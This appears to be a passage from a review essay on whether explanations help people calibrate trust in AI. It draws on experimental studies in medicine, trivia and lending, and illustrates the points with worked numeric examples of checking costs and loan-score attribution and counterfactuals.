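A person who is less accurate than the AI can improve on its answers only by recognising its mistakes, and will otherwise replace more right answers than wrong ones. That would account for the losses. It would also account for how little difference explanations made, if most of them didn't help people spot the mistakes. But the pooled experiments differed in many ways besides explanations, so the average doesn't rule out that some kinds of explanation help.

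A more recent experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose significantly after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not. They had read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so many could probably have done better by copying its answers.

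The statistics in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* imply that it had only about 27 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect on accuracy. The participants also all saw the three stages in the same order, so they may have become more confident simply because they had thought about the question for longer.

### Making people think first

These disappointing results may occur because people do not think carefully about the explanations, or because the explanations contain too little useful information even for people who do. These two causes call for different remedies.

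*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) investigated the first possibility. The 199 participants chose ingredient substitutes to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. Others used designs called cognitive forcing functions, which discourage people from accepting advice quickly. In one design, people decided before they saw the advice. In another they had to wait for it, and in a third they saw it only if they requested it.

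These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that chose software by its doctors' preferences might therefore reject the safest version. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues may have seen a similar effect in their third experiment, where people estimated prices before seeing the model.

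Deciding first takes time. It may also make people reluctant to give up their own answer, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected of their participants. And it cannot supply missing information. A doctor who studies a heat map for longer still can't tell from it whether the cloudy patch is pneumonia.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh what they might gain by checking the AI against the effort of checking. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the payment and how difficult the mazes and explanations were. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI much easier than solving the maze alone. Vasconcelos and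 colleagues suggest that explanations in earlier studies may have failed to reduce over-reliance partly because checking the AI was almost as hard with them as without them.

The reasoning can be written as a simple condition. If q is the chance the user gives to the AI being wrong, L is the loss from following a wrong output and c is the cost of checking, then checking pays when

q × L > c

Suppose a user thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a mistake would cost her €10, and checking always reveals a mistake and lets her correct it. Checking is then worth 0.2 × €10 = €2 to her. If she would pay €3 to avoid the effort of checking, she will accept the output unchecked. An explanation that reduces this amount to €1 would make her check.

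Under this condition, people should check much more when the stakes are high, because even a laborious check is worthwhile if a mistake costs €10,000. But the person who checks does not always bear the loss, and a doctor who spends ten minutes on each film keeps other patients waiting.

### Explanations that let users verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people and AI do better together only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A path drawn through a maze does this because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which usually leaves the person unable to tell whether the answer is right.

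Under this account, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A line through a maze proves that there is a way out, however the software found it. If a language model answers a question about a contract and quotes the relevant clause, a lawyer can check the answer against that clause whether or not it influenced the model. By contrast, the arithmetic in the apartment experiments described the model perfectly, but nobody could use it to verify what an apartment had sold for.

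Judging an explanation only by whether it helps people verify an answer is too narrow, because it can also help by exposing a bad reason for the answer. For example, a heat map can show that a model relied on the lettering on an X-ray. To help in this way, an explanation must be faithful to how the model works and make the bad reason noticeable. Displaying the reason may not be enough. In one experiment, participants who could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom corrected it less than those who could not.

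The two uses suggest different designs. To help a doctor verify a diagnosis, the software might direct her to a laboratory result or an earlier film that would confirm it or rule it out. To help her spot a bad reason, it might warn her that most of the score came from outside the lungs. An ordinary heat map is a poor way to verify a diagnosis, and it helps her spot a bad reason only if she looks at the right part of the film and knows what to look for.

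### Trivia players and explanations that cite evidence

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who could often recognise a right answer they had not thought of themselves. They ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. For one type of question, a team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team could keep its answer, adopt one of the AI answers or give a new one. The figures below come from 1,440 of these decisions.

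| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The human team, before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of its two AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever AI system was right, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The human team, after seeing the AI answers | 81.7% |

The teams did better than they could have by always choosing the right AI system, which is unusual given the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found. It helped that the question writers chose questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses. The teams also had expertise, and they found out during the games which systems had been right. Over the rounds, they got better at choosing between conflicting AI answers.

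Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more switching away from wrong answers. This fits Fok and Weld's account, because players could compare the citation with the question. One team's answer matched the one an AI system gave with 95% confidence, while a second system gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player said they trusted the second system's citation more, and the team switched to that system's answer, which was correct.

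But the study was observational, and Gor and colleagues acknowledge that confident systems may have written better explanations or answered easier questions, in which case players might have switched just as often without the citations. Players also seem to have based few answers on explanations. When one of the researchers coded the teams' reasons from video, agreement between the AI systems accounted for 54.8% of decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0% and explanations for 4.4%. Players may still have been influenced by explanations they didn't mention.

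The players were also drawn to features of explanations that had little to do with accuracy. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested which predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that players would choose its answer. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best predictors of a right answer, while quotations and wording similar to the question's were among the best predictors of the players' choice. The use of evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both.

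A quotation can therefore help people check an answer or just make it look well supported. If designers respond to the 12% figure by adding quotations to every answer, wrong answers will have them too, and readers who don't check will be easier to mislead. An experiment could test this by randomly adding relevant citations, irrelevant citations or none to the same right and wrong answers.

Agreement had a similar double effect. When one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team did not adopt the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time. Agreement between two systems is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes, and systems built on similar language models may make the same ones.

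### Warning laypeople about a model's limitations

A layperson has far less to check an AI's assessment of a mole against. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied whether telling laypeople about the model's weaknesses in advance helps. Each of 418 people in the United Kingdom saw 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map.

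Each participant was randomly given one of five introductions. The first gave no examples, and the next three gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth added a warning that slightly rotating or blurring an image, or changing its brightness, could greatly alter the result even though the lesion was the same. After each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy.

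The warning had little reliable effect. In some analyses of the ratings for individual cases, people who received it differed from those who saw no examples. These included half of the analyses of how well trust matched the model's performance. The groups also differed on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for earlier differences between people. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference, and trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

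The lack of learning is unsurprising, because participants did not find out which predictions were right. The trivia players received that feedback and improved. A layperson can't use a heat map to verify a melanoma diagnosis, so according to the verification account, the explanations should help little. The experiment does not test this directly, because everyone saw the same scores and heat maps, and nobody made a decision that could count as reliance.

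Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the model's performance, and the introductions added about 3%. They infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the first figure could be high even if nobody noticed anything, because the gap also changes with the model's performance. If everyone rates their trust at 70%, and the model is right for 70% of the cases in one set and 50% in another, the gap is zero for the first set and 20 points for the second. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

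In the same study, participants' ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, so they barely distinguished between the two. Theorists have good reasons to separate these concepts, but researchers cannot assume that participants will do so when rating them on a slider.

### Whether trust comes before explanation

The condition for checking also suggests that trust can affect whether people use explanations at all. If checking an output takes a user €1 worth of effort and a mistake would cost her €10, she checks when she thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, because checking is then worth €2 to her. If she comes to think it is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is worth only 50 cents, so she stops reading the explanations. Someone with no trust in the AI may not read them either, because she has already decided to ignore its output.

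A bank study provides some evidence that trust can come first. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, studied a European bank that was testing a model to help detect money laundering. The bank's existing system checked transactions against 70 to 100 fixed rules and produced alerts for investigators, most of them false alarms. The new model scored some of these alerts from 1 to 100. In one version, the bank automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which reduced investigators' workload by about 20%. In the other, staff used the scores to decide which alerts to examine first.

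Gerlings observed the work and interviewed developers, model validators, investigators and managers, conducting 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021. Gerlings and Constantiou concluded that the explanations people needed depended on who was liable for the decision, and that liability changed with how much the bank automated. An investigator who never sees a closed alert doesn't need an explanation of it, but someone must be able to justify closing it.

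In her 2025 dissertation on explainable AI in high-risk decisions, which appears to draw on the same project, Gerlings reports that data scientists and investigators, who worked closely with the model, came to trust it through familiarity. They then used explanations to improve the model or support their decisions. Compliance managers and auditors worked less closely with it and used explanations mainly for oversight and documentation. She concludes that trust influences how people use explanations, and rejects the view that explanations produce trust.

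Her evidence counts strongly against the idea that everyone needs explanations to trust a system, but it is weaker support for the reverse claim. Interviews at one bank can show how people describe their trust growing, but not what would have happened without explanations. People's jobs may also account for both their trust and their use of explanations, since a data scientist works with the model every day and an auditor has to document it. In Ventura and colleagues' study, people's general tendency to trust AI, measured before they knew about the system, was one of the most consistent predictors of their later ratings. This tendency could also affect how people judge explanations.

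Experiments that randomly assign explanations can show whether explanations change trust, at least in the task tested. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the AI left trust ratings almost unchanged but made people more likely to switch to the AI's advice when it was correct. Explanations can therefore affect reliance without first affecting reported trust.

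Trust may also change how an explanation affects reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing people explanations that support the AI's advice only when their trust is low. The hypothesis is that this will reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance, and work better than always giving explanations. A user who doubts the AI has a reason to read its explanation critically, whereas one who already trusts it may take the explanation as further reassurance.

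To find out whether trust affects the use of explanations, researchers would have to change trust first. They could show some doctors a run of cases in which the software was right and others a run in which it often failed, then give both groups the same new films with explanations that open on request. If the first group opened fewer explanations, prior trust would have reduced their use. Randomly withholding explanations from half of each group would also test whether explanations affect trust, and whether that effect depends on initial trust.

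## Healthcare: clinicians, patients and diagnostic models

Patients rarely see the software that helps to diagnose them. In the X-ray example, only the doctor sees it. Trust in medical AI therefore has two steps. The doctor judges how far to rely on the software, and the patient judges how far to trust a doctor who relies on it.

A patient can misjudge how much to trust a doctor even when she knows how accurate the doctor's diagnostic software is. Suppose the software is wrong about 20 of every 100 patients, and two doctors accept all its correct outputs. If one doctor corrects 14 of the 20 errors and the other corrects 4, the first diagnoses 94 patients correctly and the second 84. A patient who knows only that the software is 80% accurate cannot tell which doctor deserves more trust.

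### Patients, physicians and institutions

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, add the institution as a third party. The first two columns below give their three kinds of trust, and the other two apply them to the X-ray software.

| Who trusts | What they trust | What could warrant it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Physicians to interpret AI outputs responsibly | The doctor's record of catching the software's mistakes | The doctor signs off every output because the ward is busy |
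| Physicians | AI tools to provide reliable and transparent reasoning | Tests on similar patients, and faithful explanations | The heat map marks the lung, but the score came from the lettering |
| Institutions | That they can adopt the systems without compromising ethical and professional standards | Local tests, audits and clear rules about responsibility | Managers buy the software on the strength of another hospital's results |

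Mattioli and Pelillo argue that trusting a doctor differs from relying on a machine, because the patient is vulnerable and the doctor has a duty to the patient. They cite the philosophers Stephen Holland and David Stocks, who separate relying on a doctor's ordinary competence from trusting the doctor to consider one's individual needs. A patient could accept that the software is accurate on average and still doubt that the doctor has considered what is unusual about the patient's case.

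They want researchers to test whether explanations strengthen or distort trust, and they object to treating users' satisfaction as a sign of trust. They prefer explanations that help doctors decide how to intervene. One of their examples, GANterfactual, produces counterfactual chest X-rays for a pneumonia model. These images can show more clearly than a heat map what the model responds to, but altering an image to change the model's output does not treat the disease.

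### Whether doctors need explanations or better tests

Some ethicists and doctors dispute the framework's assumption that physicians need to see a tool's reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that medicine often uses treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. London would likewise accept diagnostic software whose reasoning is unknown if tests establish that it is accurate. He also warned that demanding explanations could reduce performance and delay useful systems.

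Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, but started from the weaknesses of explanations, such as doctors' tendency to assume that a heat map marks what they would have looked for themselves. They argued that current methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better basis for trust. They still saw a use for explanations in developing and auditing models.

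*From Algorithm to Bedside* gives doctors seven questions to ask before they trust a clinical AI tool. The questions cover which decision the tool should change, which patients its tests included, what it predicts, what its developers compared it with, how well it performs, what consequences its errors have and who is accountable for them. A doctor could answer all seven without knowing how the model produces its outputs.

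The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. Aspirin relieves pain much the same way in every hospital, but a network that relies on lettering in the image can fail when a hospital replaces its scanner. Regulators also expect new drug trials to measure effects on patients, whereas developers often test diagnostic software on stored films. London's argument justifies using opaque software only after tests as demanding as those for drugs.

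Mattioli and Pelillo describe critics who think accuracy is not enough. Christian Herzog argues that trust also requires justification, transparency and accountability. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to meet scientific standards, which means proposing causes that researchers can test. The practical arguments for explanation are based on consent, error detection and responsibility.

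Consent is the weakest of these reasons to explain the network itself. A patient deciding whether to take antibiotics needs to know why her doctor recommends them, what the risks are and what else she could do. The doctor can tell her this, and how often the software is wrong, without a heat map. Consent is a reason to tell patients that AI contributed to a decision, but it does not obviously require explaining the network's calculations.

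Error detection is a stronger reason for explainability. Doctors spotted the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia-risk model because they could read the model. However, they had time to study it before anyone used it on patients, whereas a doctor at the bedside has to notice a fault in one output within minutes.

Doctors answer for the decisions they make with diagnostic models. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui et al., 2026) cites a warning that doctors could become "liability sinks", who take the blame for errors they could neither understand nor prevent. It would be unfair to blame a doctor for an error she could not have caught. A heat map that misrepresents the model's reasoning would not help her catch it, and could make her look more culpable because she had apparently seen the reasons. A hospital could instead give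 her evidence she can check, or accept part of the liability itself.

### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

A 2016 American statute exempts decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

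The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains these conditions in guidance called *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. Developers who want to meet the review condition should provide, in plain language:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs as input;
- a summary of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of its validation;
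- the relevant facts about the particular patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The X-ray software cannot qualify because the statute excludes software that analyses medical images. It is a medical device, and the FDA addresses what its developer should disclose in other documents. In principles published in 2024 with the Canadian and British regulators, the FDA describes transparency as clearly communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. In draft guidance from January 2025, it suggests a model card, which is a short summary of this information for users.

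The phrase "when available" allows for opaque networks. These documents are recommendations, and a developer could follow them by clearly reporting how it tested a network whose individual outputs nobody can explain. That is close to what Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend. The rule for exempt software relies more on the doctor's own review, but a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation may still miss a mistake in it.

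### Heat maps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice such mistakes. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

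Clinicians assessed two cases without AI as a baseline and six others with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. In three of the six cases, the model was systematically biased. One version, for example, always gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The biased model's heat maps marked parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have caught the fault.

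| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heat maps | −9.1 |

Clinicians using the biased model were 2.3 points more accurate when they saw heat maps, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps might have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

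Average accuracy could hide this harm. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients trigger the bias and the results with heat maps apply to its doctors. Accuracy would rise by 4.4 points for the other 90% and fall by 9.1 points for the 10%, an overall gain of about 3 points. The hospital would record an improvement while its oldest patients received worse diagnoses, and it would have to report accuracy by age to find the problem. This supports the view that validation should come first.

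In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour instead calls for better explanation tools that clinicians can understand. The experiment tested only heat maps, so it doesn't rule out her view. A warning that a prediction depended mainly on the patient's age might have worked better.

Some researchers have tried explanations that direct clinicians back to the image. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, people judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was right in 18 cases and wrong in 6. Each X-ray always came with the same advice, so the effect of wrong advice is hard to separate from the difficulty of the images. Eye tracking can also show only whether someone looked at the evidence, not whether they read it correctly.

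### More confidence, with no clear gain in accuracy

Explanations can affect how clinicians feel about a case as well as what they decide. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians chose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. How much the AI changed their confidence depended on how its recommendations were explained. They also found cases harder when they saw the AI and its explanations. The added difficulty could be useful if an explanation led a clinician to consider a question she had overlooked, but it could waste time if the explanation only gave her more to read. The clinicians often followed part of a recommendation rather than accepting or rejecting all of it.

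In a study of clinical decision support by Naiseh and colleagues, 41 medical practitioners used four kinds of explanation and then discussed them in interviews. They thought that how much an explanation helped calibrate trust depended on its type and on whether its design suited the constraints of their job. Their views are useful to designers, but clinicians may misjudge which explanations keep them from following bad advice.

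Zhu and colleagues tested a complete system, AICare, with 16 clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics at three Chinese hospital sites. The group included doctors, nurses and medical students. AICare predicts a patient's risk from the patient's records, plots how the risk has changed, lists the factors behind it and adds a recommendation written by a language model. Each clinician judged five cases with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records, in varying order.

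| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (16 clinicians) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Mental workload, from 0 to 100 (16 clinicians) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Seconds per case (12 clinicians) | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy (8 clinicians) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |

The accuracy figures come from only eight clinicians at one hospital, who predicted whether kidney patients would die within a year. Each clinician judged five cases in each condition, and they got 25 of 40 right without AICare and 29 of 40 with it. A difference of four right answers is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. The model alone was correct for 8 of the 10 patients. Its error rates imply that 7 of the 10 survived, so labelling every patient low-risk would have been correct 70% of the time.

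Zhu and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among senior clinicians and fell from 73.3% to 60.0% among juniors. The finding for juniors is unreliable. It rests on three people, but the paper's own list of participants includes only one person at that hospital who meets its definition of a junior (five years' experience or less).

The AICare study attributes the rise in confidence to clinicians' ability to verify the AI's evidence. Interviews partly support this. One doctor said the system's emphasis on sodium made her think beyond the indicators she usually checked. Another rejected a recommendation that mentioned digestive disease when the record contained no sign of it. But the study compared AICare with no AI, so the prediction alone could have raised confidence.

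*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a design that can test whether explanations raise clinicians' confidence by helping them verify the AI's advice. Clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, and then its explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly made the explanation false by shuffling the factors and their contributions. If false explanations raised clinicians' confidence as much as true ones, verification could not be the reason.

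Higher confidence is welcome if it reflects better judgement, but it can also discourage a second opinion. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. A consultant surgeon said that colleagues can often detect a junior doctor's mistake from the uncertainty in her voice. A confident wrong answer from an AI lacks that warning sign, and the junior may not feel able to question it.

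### An agentic system and a forced ranking

A cited guideline is easier to check than a risk score. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied an agentic system, a language model that can use tools such as literature search while it works on a problem. They tested OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o, which answered directly, on 315 cases with images, drawn from sources such as exams and textbooks.

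In one case, a 24-year-old woman had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine was dangerous for a patient with her asthma, and correctly changed its answer to verapamil. A physician could confirm this by looking up the guideline.

Three American physicians reviewed the cases without being told which system had produced each answer. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 cases. They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a first-place ranking as trust and any lower ranking as a lack of trust. Ranking a wrong answer first counted as over-reliance, and ranking a right answer lower counted as aversion.

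They report over-reliance of 23.9% and aversion of 4.6% for o3 with tools, and over-reliance of 27.4% and aversion of 52.9% without tools. These percentages have different denominators, which can be worked out from the number of first places. Percentages recalculated with those denominators differ from the published ones by less than a point.

| System and answer | Cases | Ranked first | Ranked lower |
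|---|---|---|---|
| With tools, right | 110 | 105 | 5 (aversion) |
| With tools, wrong | 205 | 49 (over-reliance) | 156 |
| Without tools, right | 71 | 34 | 37 (aversion) |
| Without tools, wrong | 244 | 67 (over-reliance) | 177 |

Physicians therefore ranked 23.9% of the wrong answers first. This differs from how often a first-ranked answer was wrong, which for o3 with tools was 49 out of 154, or 32%.

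The ranking also forced some of these errors. Every case had exactly one first place, so if all three systems were wrong, the physician had to rank a wrong answer first, even if she would have used none of them. If two systems were right, only one could be ranked first. The 52.9% aversion to o3 without tools is probably due largely to this rule, since the version with tools was right more often and physicians may have ranked it first even when they thought both answers were good.

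The rankings show which of three answers physicians preferred. They do not establish that a physician would accept the risk of acting on her preferred answer, which trust requires. They also do not measure reliance, because the physicians neither made their own diagnoses first nor treated anyone. The preference itself is hard to interpret because the version with tools was both more accurate and more open about its evidence. Researchers could separate the effects of accuracy and openness by showing physicians the same answers with the tool use visible or hidden.

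Accuracy was low even though the systems could give up to five answers per case and another language model marked a response right if it contained the correct one. These results also concern a 2025 model, which Yan and colleagues chose because newer ones hid details of their tool use. A physician using a newer model would therefore have less evidence to check. Yan and colleagues call for clinical trials to find out whether greater trust improves care.

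### How patients judge a doctor who uses AI

Some doctors would rather not tell patients that they use AI. A physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) feared it would "advertise [that] I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". All the physicians in that study wanted AI tools to leave room for the routines that build patients' trust, such as explaining side effects.

There is some evidence for this fear. HealthDay's *Survey reveals public has negative perceptions of physicians using AI* describes an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician. Those who read nothing about AI gave an average of 3.88 for trustworthiness. The average was 3.66 if the physician used AI for administration, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment. People also rated the physician as less competent in every AI condition. That is hard to justify for administration, since scheduling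 appointments with AI doesn't make a doctor worse at diagnosis. In research on the same question reported by Patient Care Online (2025), the researchers called the effects relatively small and acknowledged that their scenarios were hypothetical.

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) found in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* that the way a doctor uses AI affects patient trust. In two experiments, people in Germany imagined being the patient in four eye consultations, including an emergency and a routine screening. Each participant was randomly assigned to a doctor who used no AI, AI that only highlighted features of the retinal images, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis.

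In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the AI highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Only the last score was significantly lower than the others. People were also more likely to feel that a doctor with diagnostic AI would overlook their individual circumstances, but this effect was not significant when the analysis included those who misremembered how the doctor used AI. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

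Many participants wrote that they wanted the doctor to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. The second experiment, with 570 people, tested this. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical model of trust in the doctor's decisions.

| | Doctor views the AI output along with the images | Doctor makes her own assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlights features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| AI also suggests a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.36 |

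A diagnostic suggestion from software reduced patients' trust by 0.64 points when the doctor saw it from the start. When the doctor assessed the images first, the difference was only 0.18 points and not significant. Patients use the order of work to judge whether the doctor is thinking for herself. This is reasonable, because deciding first reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals. A hospital could abuse this cue by having doctors announce a quick first opinion and then abandon it whenever the software's suggestion differs.

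The participants, mostly students with an average age of about 25, were imagining an illness. Older patients with failing sight might care less about the order of work and more about the result. The consultations also gave no information about the AI's accuracy, so the experiments could not test whether patients' trust depended on it.

AI does not always lower people's opinion of a medical professional. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. The technician checked his work in a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or worked while an AI monitored him automatically. On average, they rated his expertise 4.61 with the book, 4.99 when he asked the AI and 5.71 with automatic monitoring. The rating with automatic monitoring was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

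In half the videos, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them. Every scan ended successfully, but people trusted him less when they saw the mistakes. Their trust in the AI did not change significantly, which is reasonable because the AI made no mistakes in the videos. His higher rating under automatic monitoring is less reasonable, because the monitoring did not make him more skilled. Patients may have been crediting him with the safety of the whole procedure.

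A second opinion from an AI can also make people think less of a doctor. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had more confidence in a simulated doctor's recommendation when a chatbot agreed with it. When the chatbot disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier. These effects appeared only among people who perceived the doctor as more human-like. It is reasonable to see more uncertainty when two competent advisers disagree, but their disagreement is not evidence that the doctor was lazy.

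Information about accuracy strongly influences people when they receive it. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports a survey experiment in which 3,000 American adults compared medical visits that used AI. The AI's performance had the strongest association with trust and with the visit they chose. The presence of a clinician, oversight of the system and disclosure of representative training data also increased trust. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit and that FDA approval significantly increased their confidence.

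Respondents in that survey could take the stated performance as fact, but a real patient would have to find out how well the software and the doctors using it perform at her own hospital.

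## Finance: applicants, lenders and supervisors

Several parties may need an explanation of the same loan refusal, and each has different information. The applicant knows her own finances but not how the lender scored them. The loan officer sees the score and may have met her. The model validator, who checks the bank's models, can study thousands of past loans. The supervisor, a public authority that oversees banks, can compare one bank with another.

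Consider an invented lender that scores applicants with a simple rule, in which money is in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 0.5 × debt − 15 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant earns €40,000, owes €20,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 80 − 10 − 15 = 55, so the lender refuses her.

### What counted most and what to change

Feature attribution explains her score by comparing it with another score. Suppose the average applicant earns €50,000, owes €10,000, has never missed a payment and so scores 95. The refused applicant scores 40 points lower, and attribution divides those 40 points among the three inputs. For this rule, SHAP would divide them the same way if it treated the inputs as independent.

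| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution, in points | Change that would be enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | −20 | Income of 42.5 |
| Debt | 20 | 10 | −5 | Debt of 10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −15 | No missed payment |

The last column gives the counterfactuals, which compare the applicant with the cut-off of 60 instead of the average of 95. She is 40 points below the average but needs only 5 more points to reach the cut-off.

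The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that low income counted most, but she may then conclude that she needs a much better job, when earning €2,500 more would be enough. Debt counted least, but it may be the easiest input to change if she has €10,000 in savings. She could also combine smaller changes, such as earning €1,000 more and owing €6,000 less.

Counterfactuals also have limits as advice. The applicant cannot undo a payment she really missed. If she spends a year paying off €10,000 and the lender meanwhile raises its cut-off to 65, it will refuse her again. She may have read the counterfactual as a promise, although it was true only under the old cut-off.

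### What each explanation lets the applicant contest

Contestability means that people can challenge a decision. Schmude and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts about AI in the public sector, distinguish challenges made in court from those made outside it, and challenges people make alone from those they make together. To challenge a refusal, a borrower needs to know what to object to. She might then ask the lender to correct her data or have a person review the decision, and could go to a regulator or a court if that fails.

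The applicant's simplest objection is that the data are wrong. Suppose she made the payment on time and the bank recorded it as missed. Both explanations include the missed payment, but attribution ranks it below income, so she may think that correcting it would not help. She can see from the counterfactual that the lender would have approved the loan if the record had shown no missed payment.

Attribution is better at exposing an input that the lender should not have used. Suppose the rule also takes 4 points from anyone who lives in a certain district, and the applicant lives there. She now scores 51. Moving elsewhere would raise her score only to 55, so a list of single changes that lead to approval would not mention the district. Attribution would show the 4 points if the average applicant lives elsewhere, and she could object to them even though they did not decide her case.

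Neither explanation justifies the rule. The rule treats one missed payment as equivalent to earning €7,500 less or owing €30,000 more, and the applicant may reasonably ask why. Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive from normative explainability, and the lender has so far offered only a description. To justify the weight it gives a missed payment, the lender would need evidence from past loans. Applicants may have to act together to get that evidence, because one applicant's refusal doesn't provide it.

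To test these differences, researchers could give people refusals based on records with a planted error, explain some refusals by attribution and others by counterfactuals, and count how many people in each group dispute the error.

### What the lender and the supervisor need to know

The loan officer has to decide whether the scoring rule suits a particular applicant. The rule gives a nurse on a steady salary and a farmer with one good harvest the same score if their figures match. To decide, the officer needs to know how often borrowers with similar scores default, which figures nobody has verified, and whether she may override the result. Being told that income lowered the score by 20 points does not help her make that decision.

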